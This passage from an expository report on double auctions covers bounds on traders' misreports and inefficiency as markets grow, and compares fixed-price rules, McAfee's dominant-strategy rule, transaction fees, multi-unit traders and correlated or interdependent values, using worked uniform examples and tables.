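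The same buyer would bid more in a larger market. With m traders on each side, its shaded bid is m/(m + 1) × 0.5, which exceeds that seller's cost of 0.4 once m is greater than 4. With five traders on each side, the buyer bids 0.417.

### A limit on misreports in every symmetric equilibrium

Other distributions rarely give such a simple formula, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Satterthwaite and Williams therefore looked for a limit that holds in every equilibrium where sellers report truthfully and all buyers use the same bidding strategy. In their model, sellers' costs come from a distribution F, with density f, and buyers' values come from a different distribution G.

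They first showed that with at least two traders on each side, a buyer with a higher value must bid strictly more. Suppose all buyers with values between 0.5 and 0.6 bid 0.45. Sometimes they would tie at the market price with too few units for all of them, and a lottery would decide who got one. A buyer who bid slightly more would avoid the lottery at almost no cost, so bidding 0.45 could not be a best reply for all of them. This argument needs a second buyer. It rules out equilibria in which strategies move in steps, which are among the many equilibria with one buyer and one seller.

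The trade-off is the same as before, except that a buyer who raises its bid can now overtake either a seller's offer or another buyer's shaded bid. The chance of overtaking a buyer depends on the strategy that Satterthwaite and Williams were trying to find. But whatever the strategy is, this chance cannot be negative. The benefit from overtaking sellers alone therefore cannot exceed the cost of a higher price:

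(v − b) · m · f(b) · K ≤ M.

Here K is the probability that a seller's offer at b would be the one to beat, given the reports of the other m − 1 buyers and m − 1 sellers. M is again the probability that the buyer's own bid sets the price. The two probabilities describe nearly the same event in groups that differ by one seller, so M/K stays below a fixed limit as the market grows. Dividing both sides by m · f(b) · K then gives Theorem 5.3, the main result:

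v − b ≤ κ(v) / m for every m ≥ 2 and every v strictly between 0 and 1.

The function κ depends on the two distributions but not on m or on the choice of equilibrium. Williams later proved a version for unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, in which the smaller number replaces m.

Satterthwaite and Williams also showed that if the inequality rules out a combination of value and bid in one market, it rules out the same combination in every larger market. As traders are added, the lower limit on a buyer's equilibrium bid rises towards the buyer's true value. In the uniform case, the lower limit with one buyer and one seller is half the buyer's value, so no buyer in a larger market bids less than half.

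The theorem's bound on misreports shrinks at the right rate but is well above the actual misreport. For uniform values, κ(v) = v(2 − v)/(1 − v). With six traders on each side, this limits a buyer with a value of 0.5 to shading its bid by at most 0.25, but in equilibrium the buyer bids only 0.071 below its value. With 11 or fewer traders on each side, the bound is useless for a buyer with a value of 0.9 because it allows a bid of zero. The rate cannot be improved, since the misreport in the uniform equilibrium is v/(m + 1), which falls no faster than 1/m.

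Satterthwaite and Williams also conclude from the theorem that limits on traders' reasoning should matter little in a large market, if equilibrium bids there are close to traders' true values. This matters because their model assumes that traders can work out an equilibrium, which real traders may be unable to do. The conclusion seems plausible for traders who simply report their values, but the theorem does not cover traders who bid in some other mistaken way.

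### Why the loss falls with the square of m

A misreport of order 1/m causes a relative loss of only order 1/m². When shading prevents a worthwhile trade, a buyer with value v has bid b, which is below the price, and a seller whose cost c is below v has offered at least the price. The seller's offer is truthful, so c is higher than b, and the missed gain, v − c, is smaller than the buyer's misreport, v − b. In the example, the missed gain was 0.1 and the misreport 0.167. Each misreport is at most a constant divided by m, so the gain from each missed trade is too.

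The number of missed trades also stays limited. Buyers who miss out have true values above the price by no more than their misreport, so their values lie in a strip whose width is of order 1/m. Doubling the number of buyers doubles the number of values in a strip of given width but also halves the strip's width, so on average the strip contains about the same number of buyers in a market of any size.

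As under the best mechanism, the market thus loses a roughly constant number of trades, each worth on the order of 1/m. Total gains from trade grow in proportion to m, so the relative inefficiency is O(1/m²).

Satterthwaite and Williams computed the expected gains for the uniform equilibrium in markets with two or more traders on each side, and compared them with those of the best possible mechanism. For one buyer and one seller, the formula b = v/2 gives expected gains of 1/8. The last two columns below follow from the realised gains, because gains again average 1/2 per trade. They do so here because payments balance and a buyer with value 0 or a seller with cost 1 has an expected gain of zero.

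| Traders on each side | Realised gains | Gains lost | Gains lost under best mechanism | Trades lost per round | Average gain of a lost trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1250 | 25.0% | 15.6% | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.3704 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 0.259 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.6223 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.255 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.8733 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.253 | 0.061 |
| 6 | 1.3742 | 0.75% | 0.69% | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 1.8745 | 0.42% | 0.39% | 0.251 | 0.031 |
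| 10 | 2.3747 | 0.26% | 0.25% | 0.251 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 2.8748 | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.250 | 0.021 |

The figures fit the argument closely, even for very small markets. Shading prevents about a quarter of a trade per round at every market size, and the average value of a lost trade is close to 1/(4m) when each side has at least two traders. Doubling the market from six to twelve traders on each side cuts the relative loss to about a quarter.

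With one buyer and one seller, letting the buyer name the price wastes much more than the best mechanism does. The difference is less than two percentage points with two traders on each side and about 0.06 points with six. At that size, a designer who knew the distributions exactly and tailored the rules to them would gain almost nothing over an auctioneer who only sorts bids and offers. These figures cover only uniformly distributed values, but Satterthwaite and Williams later proved that no voluntary, self-financing mechanism has a worst-case loss that falls faster than the double auction's as traders are added.

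These results also weaken the criticism that traders under sealed-bid rules will want to reopen the market. Equilibrium bids rise strictly with values, so anyone who knows the strategies can work out the true values from the bids and see whether worthwhile trades remain. Satterthwaite and Williams argue that the problem fades in large markets because so little is left to trade. In the uniform case, the remaining gains are 0.030 per round with two traders on each side and 0.005 with twelve.

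### When both sides misreport

The buyer's bid auction is easier to analyse than other double auctions because its sellers report truthfully. With k = 0, the price is L, buyers report truthfully, and sellers ask for more than their cost. All the results above also hold in this case, with the roles of buyers and sellers reversed. If k is strictly between 0 and 1, traders on both sides can influence the price at which they trade, so both sides misreport.

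The simple calculation for a buyer who believes that everyone else is truthful can be adapted to this case. A buyer whose bid is the upper figure, H, now raises the price by only k cents for each cent it adds to its bid. The cost of bidding more falls in proportion, so a buyer who bids b understates its value by k · F(b)/(m · f(b)). By the same reasoning, a seller who offers a overstates its cost by (1 − k) · (1 − F(a))/(m · f(a)). About half of all values lie below the market price, so F is close to 1/2 near that price. The two misreports there add up to about 1/(2m · f) whatever k is, and k mainly decides how the total is split between buyer and seller. With twelve uniform traders on each side and k = 1/2, a buyer and a seller near the market price would each misreport by about 0.02. With k = 1, the buyer alone would misreport, by about 0.04.

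This is not a proof, because each side's best misreport depends on how much the other side misreports. Satterthwaite and Williams conjectured that the O(1/m) rate holds for every k, and their numerical calculations supported this. Rustichini and colleagues proved it five years later, and their O(1/m²) bound on the inefficiency also holds when both sides misreport.

Their result also makes it less important which equilibrium the traders play. With one buyer and one seller, some equilibria are much less efficient than others. In a large market, every equilibrium that the theorem covers is within O(1/m) of truthful bidding, so these equilibria are also close to each other.

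### The equilibrium in which nobody trades

In one equilibrium, bids and asks never approach traders' true values, however large the market is. Every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, so no trade takes place. No trader can change this alone, because a buyer who bids more still faces sellers asking 1, and a seller who asks less still faces buyers bidding 0. Satterthwaite and Williams call this a stand-off, and its relative inefficiency is 100% for any number of traders.

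Theorem 5.3 excludes the stand-off by assuming that sellers use their dominant strategy. This is reasonable in the buyer's bid auction, where a seller never does better by asking for 1 than by asking for its cost, and does worse if any buyer bids seriously. The theorem for other values of k needs a different restriction. Fudenberg, Mobius and Szeidl (2004), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Large Double Auctions*, describe that theorem as a result about symmetric equilibria in which reports increase with values. This excludes the stand-off, where reports do not depend on values.

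They also point out that Rustichini and colleagues did not prove that equilibria of this kind exist. The theorem shows that any such equilibrium must be nearly efficient, but it would apply to nothing if the stand-off were the only equilibrium. For uniform values and k = 1, the formula m · v/(m + 1) gives such an equilibrium for every m. Williams proved existence more generally for the buyer's bid auction, where the sellers' truthfulness simplifies the problem.

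Part of the difficulty with other rules is that when several traders bid the same amount, a tiny change in one trader's bid can make its profit jump. A trader facing a tie may then have no best reply, because it wants to outbid the others by as little as possible, and any margin it picks could be smaller. *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions* (Jackson and Swinkels 2005) gave the first general proof that double auctions have an equilibrium. The proof allows for reserve prices, entry costs and traders who want several units, and the set of equilibria does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. However, traders may randomise among bids in these equilibria. *Corrigendum to “Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Actions”* (de Castro 2006) repaired the part of the proof that guarantees some trade.

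Fudenberg and colleagues proved that large markets have an equilibrium in which no trader randomises. All buyers follow one strategy and all sellers another, reports rise with values, and each report is within order 1/N of the trader's true value, where N is the total number of traders. Their proof starts from an auction with two small disturbances. With a small probability, the auctioneer ignores the bids and draws a price at random, and anyone may trade at it. This prevents the stand-off, because a trader with no other chance to trade does best by reporting its true value. The auctioneer also adds a little noise to the ordinary price, so that profits no longer jump at ties and a best reply always exists.

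In a large disturbed auction, a trader's report seldom sets the price, so the best reply to nearly truthful reports is also nearly truthful. But it could be somewhat further from the truth than those reports. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore first restricted traders to reports within a narrow band around the truth, and used a fixed-point theorem to find strategies that are best replies to one another within the band. They then used the argument of Rustichini and colleagues to show that no trader would want to leave the band if allowed to. Finally, they let both disturbances shrink to zero.

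Their theorem also allows values to be correlated. A buyer with a high value then infers that others probably have high values too, which changes its estimate of how likely its bid is to set the price. In a small market, this might lead a buyer to bid less when its value is higher. But the inference affects the bid only through the incentive to misreport, so its effect is small when misreports are small.

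The proof does not establish how many traders are enough. Outside special cases such as the uniform one, the evidence for small markets comes mostly from computation. Satterthwaite and colleagues computed equilibria of the buyer's bid auction with as few as two traders on each side, in a model with correlated values. In one of their cases, extremely high and low values are so common that a single buyer facing a single seller would want to lower any bid, so no equilibrium exists. With two buyers and two sellers, they found an equilibrium.

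## How other trading rules compare

A double auction sets its price from what traders report. A simpler rule fixes the price in advance and uses only whether each trader is willing to trade at it. As traders join, losses fall much more slowly under the fixed-price rule, so the number of traders alone cannot explain the fast fall in a double auction.

### A price fixed in advance

Gresik and Satterthwaite studied a rule that fixes the price in advance at the competitive level, which is 0.5 in the uniform case. Buyers with values above 0.5 and sellers with costs below it offer to trade, and nobody has a reason to lie, because no report can change the price. On average, half the buyers and half the sellers are willing to trade, but the two numbers rarely match. If seven buyers and five sellers come forward, a lottery decides which five buyers get a unit.

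The mismatch grows with √m, as does the typical gap between the number of heads in m coin tosses and m/2. In the uniform case, the lottery shuts out about √(m/π) willing traders, which is about two when each side has 12 traders and between five and six when each side has 100. A buyer who values the good at 0.95 is as likely to lose the lottery as one who values it at 0.55, so each trader shut out would have gained 0.25 on average, whatever the market's size. The total loss therefore grows with √m while the available gains grow with m, so relative inefficiency falls only as 1/√m.

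In the uniform case, Gresik and Satterthwaite calculate that a fixed price loses 25% of the possible gains from trade with one trader on each side, 16.1% with six and 12.6% with twelve. The best possible mechanism loses 0.7% with six and 0.17% with twelve. By the same calculation, the fixed price still loses 5.2% with 100 traders on each side, and the loss falls below 1% only with about 3,100.

Replacing the lottery with a ranking by reported value would not help, because a buyer who wants the good at the fixed price would report whatever value it needed to rank first. To favour the buyers who value the good most, a rule has to attach some disadvantage to a high report, and a fixed price cannot do this.

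The designer also has to know the distributions to find the right price. If the price in the uniform case is 0.6 instead of 0.5, only 40% of buyers are willing to trade, and the market loses about 20% of the available gains however many traders join. One remedy is to split the traders at random into two halves, calculate the best price from each half's reports, and use that price in the other half. *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) gives the loss under this method as O(√(ln k / k)), where k is the number of efficient trades. This is nearly the same slow rate as for a correctly fixed price.

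A fixed price does better with one buyer and one seller, where the double auction is weakest. McAfee proved in 2007 that it realises at least a certain share of the available gains, equal to the probability that the seller's cost is below the price or the probability that the buyer's value is above it, whichever is smaller. The gain from any worthwhile trade is at most the buyer's gain at that price plus the seller's, counting a gain as zero if that trader would refuse. A willing buyer's gain is realised whenever the seller is also willing, and a willing seller's whenever the buyer is, which gives the two probabilities. If the buyer's median value exceeds the seller's median cost, any price between the medians therefore realises at least half of the available gains. McAfee found that a fixed price achieves at least 86% of what the best mechanism can when the distributions are exponential.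 He also values its simplicity, since it leaves traders little room for mistakes.

### Dropping the least valuable trade

With more traders, a rule can let reports set the price and still make honesty a dominant strategy for both buyers and sellers. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) gives such a rule, which requires no knowledge of the distributions. The auctioneer ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up, and pairs them off in that order. Suppose the buyer's value is at least the seller's cost in the first k pairs, which are the efficient trades. The auctioneer then calculates the midpoint between the next buyer's value and the next seller's cost.

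- If the midpoint lies between the kth seller's cost and the kth buyer's value, all k pairs trade at that price.
- If it does not, or if there is no next buyer or seller, the kth pair does not trade. The other buyers each pay the kth buyer's value, and the other sellers each receive the kth seller's cost.

In the earlier example, the buyers are at 0.9 and 0.5 and the sellers at 0.3 and 0.4. Both pairs should trade, but there is no third pair to set the price, so the auctioneer drops the pair at 0.5 and 0.4. The buyer at 0.9 pays 0.5, the seller at 0.3 receives 0.4, and the auctioneer keeps the remaining 0.1. If a buyer at 0.35 and a seller at 0.55 joined the market, both original pairs would trade at 0.45, the midpoint between the newcomers' values.

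No trader can gain by lying, because those who trade never set their own price. In the first case, the buyer who values a unit at 0.5 could get one by bidding more than 0.9. But the buyer at 0.9 would then be in the last pair, so the price would be 0.9, which is more than the unit is worth to the buyer who lied. McAfee notes that an auctioneer could also run the procedure aloud, with a bid price and an asked price.

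Since the dropped trade is the least valuable of k, it accounts for at most 1/k of the available gains, whatever the traders' values are. The expected loss is far smaller in a large uniform market, where the auctioneer drops a trade in about half of all rounds and the dropped trade is worth about 1/m on average. The expected loss is therefore about 1/(2m) per round, out of available gains of m/4. This gives a relative inefficiency of about 2/m², which is eight times that of the double auction but falls at the same rate.

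This seems to conflict with the 1992 working paper by Rustichini and colleagues, which gives the inefficiency of a "dual price mechanism", presumably McAfee's, as O(1/m). The auctioneer's surplus can explain the difference. When the auctioneer drops a trade, buyers pay more than sellers receive. The gap equals the gain from the dropped trade, about 1/m, and the auctioneer keeps it on each of the remaining m/2 or so trades. The auctioneer therefore collects about 1/2 in those rounds. The average over all rounds is about 1/4, which is about 1/m of the available gains. The loss is of order 1/m if only the traders' gains count, and of order 1/m² if the auctioneer's surplus counts too.

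The auctioneer's surplus can be much larger for particular values and costs. Segal-Halevi and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten traders on each side. Nine buyers value the good at $100 and one at $99, while nine sellers have a cost of $0 and one has a cost of $1. The auctioneer excludes the $99 buyer and the $1 seller, charges the other buyers $99 each and pays the other sellers $1 each. The trades create $900 of a possible $998 in gains, but the traders keep only $18 and the auctioneer takes $882. A government selling licences might welcome the revenue, but traders on an exchange might move to another operator.

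Returning the surplus is difficult because a trader whose report affects its refund has a new reason to lie. According to Segal-Halevi and colleagues, refund schemes that keep traders truthful can return much of the surplus but never all of it. They also describe an earlier proposal to choose at random between a rule that produces a surplus and the efficient mechanism, which needs a subsidy, with odds that make the surplus cover the deficit on average. But the designer again needs to know the distributions to set those odds.

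### What it costs to make honesty dominant

Segal-Halevi and colleagues keep all the money among the traders by using a single price, the highest that clears the market. If the kth buyer's value sets this price, that buyer does not trade, and a lottery excludes one of the k sellers. Otherwise all k pairs trade. In the example with buyers at 0.9 and 0.5, the price is 0.5, and the buyer at 0.9 buys from one of the two sellers at random. The expected gain is 0.55, all of which goes to the traders. Under McAfee's rule, the gain is 0.6, of which the traders keep 0.5.

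The lottery is necessary because all k sellers want to sell at this price. If the auctioneer always excluded the seller with the highest cost, that seller would understate its cost to avoid exclusion. But a randomly excluded seller may have a very low cost, so the loss per excluded seller doesn't shrink as the market grows. In a large uniform market, a lottery happens in about half of all rounds and loses about 1/4 in gains from trade each time, so the relative inefficiency is about 1/(2m).

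The price under this rule is the same function of the reports as in the buyer's bid double auction. The difference is that a buyer whose bid sets the price gets a unit in the double auction and goes without here, which removes the reason to shade. In large uniform markets, removing the incentive to misreport costs far more than the misreports do:

| Rule | Relative inefficiency, large uniform market | With 100 traders on each side |
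|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, correctly set | 0.56/√m | 5.2% |
| McAfee's rule, counting only traders' gains | 1/m | 1% |
| Single price with a lottery | 1/(2m) | 0.5% |
| McAfee's rule, counting the auctioneer's surplus | 2/m² | 0.02% |
| Buyer's bid double auction | 1/(4m²) | 0.0025% |

The double auction's figure assumes that buyers play the equilibrium, which requires them to know the distributions and the number of traders. The truthful rules need neither assumption. With 100 traders on each side, a loss of half a percent may be acceptable in return, but the loss is much larger in small markets. With two traders on each side and uniform values, McAfee's rule loses about 23% of the available gains even counting the auctioneer's surplus, compared with 7.4% for the buyer's bid auction.

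*A dominant strategy, double clock auction with estimation-based tatonnement* (Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2021) extends truthful trading to the harder case where traders can buy or sell several units and value each one differently. Its auction never runs a deficit, and sincere bidding is a dominant strategy. The auction estimates demand and supply from the bids, so the outcome approaches efficiency in large markets.

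### The worst case over distributions

Comparisons based on uniformly distributed values might favor a rule that happens to suit that distribution. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* (2002), Satterthwaite and Williams avoided this problem by adapting the way computer scientists often rank algorithms, which is by how running time grows with input size, taking the hardest input of each size. For each market size m, they took the pair of distributions, from a given range, under which a rule has the highest relative inefficiency, meaning it loses the largest share of the gains. They then ranked rules by how fast this worst-case loss falls as m grows.

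Their main result is that, among rules that are incentive compatible, satisfy the participation constraint and balance their budget on average, none has a worst-case loss that falls faster than the k-double auction's. Balancing on average allows a rule to run a deficit in some rounds if it makes up for it in others, whereas the double auction's payments balance every time. The competing rules may also use the distributions F and G, which the double auction does not use. A designer who knows the distributions therefore cannot improve on the double auction's worst-case rate.

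The criterion ignores constants, however. It ranks a rule that loses 100/m² equal to one that loses 1/(4m²), although the first is useless for ten traders. The ranking also does not show whether some other rule does better for a given pair of distributions. Such a rule could only have a smaller constant, not a faster rate, because Tatur's lower limit applies to given distributions and not only to the worst ones.

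Satterthwaite and Williams checked markets with two, four and eight traders on each side numerically and found that the gain was marginal at most. This is good evidence that the asymptotic ranking is relevant to small markets, though these examples cannot rule out an unusual distribution for which the difference is large.

### Charging a fee on each trade

Running a market usually costs money. Tatur studied a double auction in which traders pay a fixed fee when they trade, and showed that a suitable fee can produce any chosen budget surplus or deficit. In large markets, the auction's loss is close to the smallest that any voluntary, incentive compatible mechanism with the same surplus or deficit can achieve.

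In the uniform case, shading prevents trades whose gains are below about 1/(2m), and a fee of t per trade raises this threshold to about 1/(2m) + t. The loss is proportional to the square of the threshold, so a fee of 1/(2m) quadruples it to about 1/(4m) per round. The fee raises a total of 1/4 from m/2 trades. McAfee's rule raises the same amount but loses about 1/(2m), twice as much. Paying traders 1/(2m) per trade instead offsets the shading, so a total subsidy of 1/4 can make a large market almost fully efficient.

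These fees shrink as the market grows. If the fee per trade instead stays at 0.1, a uniform market loses about 1% of the available gains no matter how many traders join. Jantschgi, Nax and colleagues (2022), in *Double Auctions and Transaction Costs*, call such losses unavoidable under fixed fees and fees proportional to the price, but found that both preserve the main large-market properties of the double auction. A fee on the spread, the difference between a trader's bid and the market price, can avoid the loss. But it gives traders a reason to misreport even when they cannot move the price, and in large markets this misreporting may cause the market to fail. Jantschgi and colleagues conclude that fixed or price-based fees are often best in large markets, while spread fees may be better in small ones.

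### Extra traders and guaranteed shares

Computer scientists have also asked whether adding traders can make up for a simple rule's losses. *Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Welfare Maximization in Two-Sided Markets* (Babaioff, Goldner and Gonczarowski, 2019) compares a variant of McAfee's rule, run in a market with added traders, to full efficiency in the original market. The Bulow-Klemperer theorem, which concerns ordinary auctions, states that under standard conditions a seller earns more by attracting one extra bidder than by using the best possible auction rules.

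For example, suppose a market has one seller and two buyers, with all three values uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer with the higher value gets the good and pays the other buyer's value, provided the seller's cost is below that price. Nobody can influence the price at which they trade, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Trade occurs when the seller's cost is the lowest of the three values, which has probability 1/3, and the average gain from a trade is 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 1/6, the same as from efficient trade between the seller and a single buyer.

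Adding a buyer thus makes up for the effect of private information in this example, but it also raises the available gains to 1/4, and the rule loses a third of them. Matching the gains available in the original market is easier than capturing nearly all of those in the larger one. Babaioff and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the number of traders that must join, which apply to a large class of mechanisms.

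Other researchers study the share of the gains that a simple rule guarantees for any distributions of the traders' values. In the random-offerer mechanism for two traders, a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This mechanism realises 75% of the available gains in the uniform case. In *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) proved that it always realises at least 1/e of the gains (about 37%), up from an earlier bound of 1/π (about 32%). *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) puts the guarantee for the best possible two-party mechanism at one half.

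Bei and colleagues' result also covers markets in which only some buyer-seller pairs can trade. They showed that, in such markets, a generalised version of the mechanism cannot guarantee more than 1/e. Their proof uses markets in which each buyer can trade with only one seller and a capacity limit restricts which trades can happen together.

Adding traders does not reduce the share of gains lost if the market is a collection of separate pairs. With a thousand uniform pairs and no capacity limit, even the best mechanism loses 15.6% of the available gains, the same as with one pair. In a double auction, a buyer who bids below its value risks losing the unit to another buyer, but a separate pair has no other buyer.

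## Large traders, uneven markets and correlated values

The theorems on double auctions assume that there are as many buyers as sellers, each trader deals in one unit, values are independent, and every trader knows exactly what the good is worth to it. Few real markets meet all four conditions. Having more buyers than sellers, or the reverse, does little harm, but if one of the other three conditions fails badly enough, part of the bargaining loss remains no matter how many traders join.

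### More buyers than sellers

*Existence and convergence of equilibria in the buyer's bid double auction* (Williams, 1991) extended the results of Satterthwaite and Williams to markets with m buyers and n sellers. A buyer misreports their value by at most a constant divided by the smaller of m and n. A market with 5 buyers and 500 sellers therefore gets roughly the same guarantee as a market with 5 of each.

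The uniform case shows why extra sellers don't improve the guarantee. In the buyer's bid auction, a bid b sets the price when exactly m of the other figures lie below it. The distance from b to the nearest of those m figures is about b/m however many sellers there are, so the equilibrium bid is still m · v/(m + 1). With two buyers, a buyer who values the good at 0.9 bids 0.6 whether there are two sellers or two hundred.

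This large misreport causes very little loss. With two buyers and 200 sellers, the price is usually around 0.015, so the buyer who bids 0.6 still gets its unit. A buyer loses a worthwhile trade by shading only if its value is close to the price.

Buyers can also outnumber sellers. Zacharias and Williams studied such markets in *Ex Post Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (2001). In the simplest example, one seller with a single unit faces m buyers. The highest figure submitted sets the price, so the auction works like an ordinary sealed-bid auction in which the seller has a secret minimum price.

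Suppose values are uniform and the highest buyer's value is v. A worthwhile trade fails only when the seller's cost lies between that buyer's bid and v, a gap of v/(m + 1). Averaged over the seller's possible costs, the available gain is v²/2 and the lost gain is half the square of the gap. The relative inefficiency is therefore exactly 1/(m + 1)², which is 25% with one buyer and 0.8% with ten. Williams's bound stays constant here because the smaller side never grows, so it can be far above the actual loss when buyers outnumber sellers.

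### One seller with many units

The lone seller did little harm because the buyers had to compete for its only unit. Now suppose the seller owns m units, one for each of the m buyers, and each unit costs it the same amount c, which only the seller knows. The cost and the buyers' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The derivation below applies Myerson and Satterthwaite's method to this case. It is original to this report and is not a published theorem.

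Let qᵢ be the probability that buyer i gets a unit, given everyone's reports. The best mechanism maximises the expected gains from trade,

E[ Σ qᵢ · (vᵢ − c) ],

subject to the budget condition. Buyer i's virtual value is 2vᵢ − 1, as in the two-trader problem. A seller that overstates its cost gains the difference on every unit it sells, so the rent it must receive for honesty grows in proportion to its sales. Its virtual cost is therefore still 2c per unit, and the budget condition is

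E[ Σ qᵢ · ((2vᵢ − 1) − 2c) ] ≥ 0.

Both expressions are sums with one term for each buyer. The seller has enough units for everyone, so serving one buyer never prevents serving another, and the mechanism can choose each qᵢ separately.

As before, the standard method scores each trade by its gain plus λ times its contribution to the budget. Buyer i should get a unit whenever

(vᵢ − c) + λ · ((2vᵢ − 1) − 2c) ≥ 0,

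which is the same as vᵢ − c ≥ λ/(1 + 2λ). This threshold is the same for every buyer. Each buyer also makes the same expected contribution to the budget, so the total is m times the contribution of a single buyer–seller pair. It reaches zero at the threshold that balances the budget for one pair, which is 1/4.

The best mechanism thus realises 9/64 per buyer out of an available 1/6, so it loses 15.6% of the gains for any number of buyers. Traders can reach this optimum by playing the sealed-price game m times, with the same strategies as in the two-trader case. If the seller can instead dictate a price, it charges (1 + c)/2, and the market loses 25% of the gains for every m.

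Additional buyers reveal more about demand, but their reports contain no information about the seller's cost, c. Only the seller knows c, and it determines which of the m trades are worthwhile. If m independent sellers each owned one unit instead, each seller's cost would matter for about one trade.

One equal competitor would be enough to remove the loss. Suppose a second seller also had m units and the same cost, and both sellers knew this. If they posted prices, each would undercut the other until the price reached c, and every worthwhile trade would happen.

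The same reasoning covers cases in between. Suppose twelve units are for sale and buyers want twelve in total, but a few large traders on each side hold equal shares. If each trader values all its units equally, every quantity in the optimisation scales up by the size of a share, and the relative inefficiency depends only on the number of traders. With uniform values, the best mechanism loses

- 0.17% with twelve traders on each side,
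- 1.5% with four traders on each side, who deal in three units each,
- 5.6% with two on each side, who deal in six units each, and
- 15.6% with one on each side.

### Traders who want several units

Many real traders want more than one unit but only a small part of the total. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) studied auctions in which all winners pay the same price and each bidder can buy up to two units. They showed that bidders offer less for a second unit than it is worth to them, because that offer may set the price they pay for both units. They also argued that the usual assumption of one unit per bidder had given economists misleading intuitions.

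The earlier calculation for the buyer's bid auction gives the size of this effect. Suppose a buyer believes that everyone else reports truthfully. If its bid for a jth unit sets the price, raising that bid by a cent costs it j cents instead of one, so it shades that bid about j times as far.

For example, suppose twelve units are for sale, buyers want twelve in total, and all values are uniformly distributed. A buyer who values three units at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would bid about 0.64, 0.51 and 0.40. A buyer who wants only one unit and values it at 0.5 would bid 0.46. In a market ten times as large, the first buyer's bid for its third unit rises to 0.49, so wanting three units hardly affects the bid. A larger market therefore brings bids closer to true values when a buyer wants a fixed number of units, but not when it wants a fixed share of the market. A buyer who wants every unit, for instance,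 bids half its value however large the market is.

Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, proved that auctions with this kind of shading still become nearly efficient as they grow, even when bidders want several units and their values come from different distributions. The result also allows for uncertainty about total supply and demand, but it applies to auctions in which only buyers bid.

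*Efficiency of large double auctions* (Cripps and Swinkels, 2006) extends this line of work to markets where sellers also act strategically. Traders may own or want several units, their values may be asymmetric and correlated, and who takes part may be uncertain. As the market grows, every equilibrium with trade becomes efficient, and for any α above zero the inefficiency disappears at the rate 1/n^(2−α), where n is the market's size. This is almost the quadratic rate of the basic theorem. With α = 0.1, a tenfold increase in traders cuts the bound on the loss by a factor of about 79, compared with 100 at the full quadratic rate.

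### Values that move together

The theorem of Cripps and Swinkels requires "a little independence", meaning that traders' values may be closely related, but no trader's value can be fully predictable from the others'.

An extreme example shows why a condition like this is necessary. Suppose that all m buyers have the same value v and all m sellers have the same cost c, with v and c independent and uniform. Sellers ask for c, since honesty is their dominant strategy in the buyer's bid auction. There is a unit for every buyer, so a buyer who bids less than the others still gets one if it bids more than c. Its low bid also sets the price. The buyer is therefore in the same position as a single buyer facing a single seller, and its best bid is v/2.

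If the other buyers bid more than v/2, this buyer gains by bidding less than they do. So in every symmetric equilibrium, buyers bid at most half their value, and the market loses at least 25% of the gains for every m. In an ordinary large market, other traders' figures fill the gap between c and v, and a buyer who bids too far below its value loses its unit to another trader, but here the gap stays empty however many traders there are.

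Cripps and Swinkels did not compute any equilibria, as Satterthwaite and colleagues point out, so their theorem does not show how many traders are enough. Satterthwaite and colleagues used a simpler model that they could solve. In it, each trader's value is the sum of a common state, which nobody observes, and a personal term. Before learning their own values, the traders have no idea what the state is, much as traders may have no idea of the price before a market opens.

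A trader can then infer from its own value how far above or below it other values are likely to be, and this inference is the same whether its value is high or low. Each buyer therefore bids its value minus the same constant. Satterthwaite and colleagues proved that if the numbers of buyers and sellers grow in proportion, this constant shrinks at least as fast as one over the market's size, and the relative inefficiency shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of that size. The proof requires that very low personal terms are not too common, which is true of the normal distribution.

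In the example with normally distributed personal terms, a buyer shades its bid by 0.69 standard deviations of the personal term when the market has two traders on each side, and by 0.08 when it has 16 on each side. The share of gains lost falls from about 8% to 0.07%. Correlation between values therefore does not slow convergence in this model, even though each trader can infer something about the others' values from its own.

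In small markets where values form two clusters, bids that look like an equilibrium may not be one. *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018) gives an example with three buyers and two sellers, in which each personal term is equally likely to lie near −1.25 or near +1.25. If all buyers shade their bids by 0.93, none of them gains from a small change, but a buyer gains by shading by 1.80 instead.

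The large change is profitable because the figure the buyer has to beat is often in the lower cluster, far below the buyer's value. In those cases a much lower bid still wins a unit, and the buyer pays less. The example has no symmetric equilibrium in which each buyer bids its value minus a constant, but there may still be equilibria in which buyers use different strategies or randomise.

Adding one buyer and one seller restores the symmetric equilibrium. As the market grows, the distribution of the figure a buyer must beat loses its separate clumps and approaches a normal curve, so a buyer can no longer profit by aiming at the lower clump. The symmetric equilibrium therefore fails only in particular small markets, and this does not affect how fast large markets become efficient.

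### Values that depend on what others know

The discussion so far has assumed that traders know what the good is worth to them. A buyer of shares or drilling rights does not, and would often revise its estimate if it learned what the other traders knew. Economists call such values interdependent. *Asymptotic Efficiency in Large Exchange Economies with Asymmetric Information* (Gul and Postlewaite, 1992) studies efficiency under this kind of uncertainty in general exchange economies rather than double auctions.

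A market with interdependent values must bring together scattered information as well as move goods. *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Reny and Perry, 2006) gives an example in which a double auction does both perfectly. The market has so many traders that none can affect the price, and half of them are buyers. An unknown state ω is uniform between 0 and 1, and each trader receives a private signal x that is uniform between 0 and ω. The good is worth x + ω to a trader with signal x.

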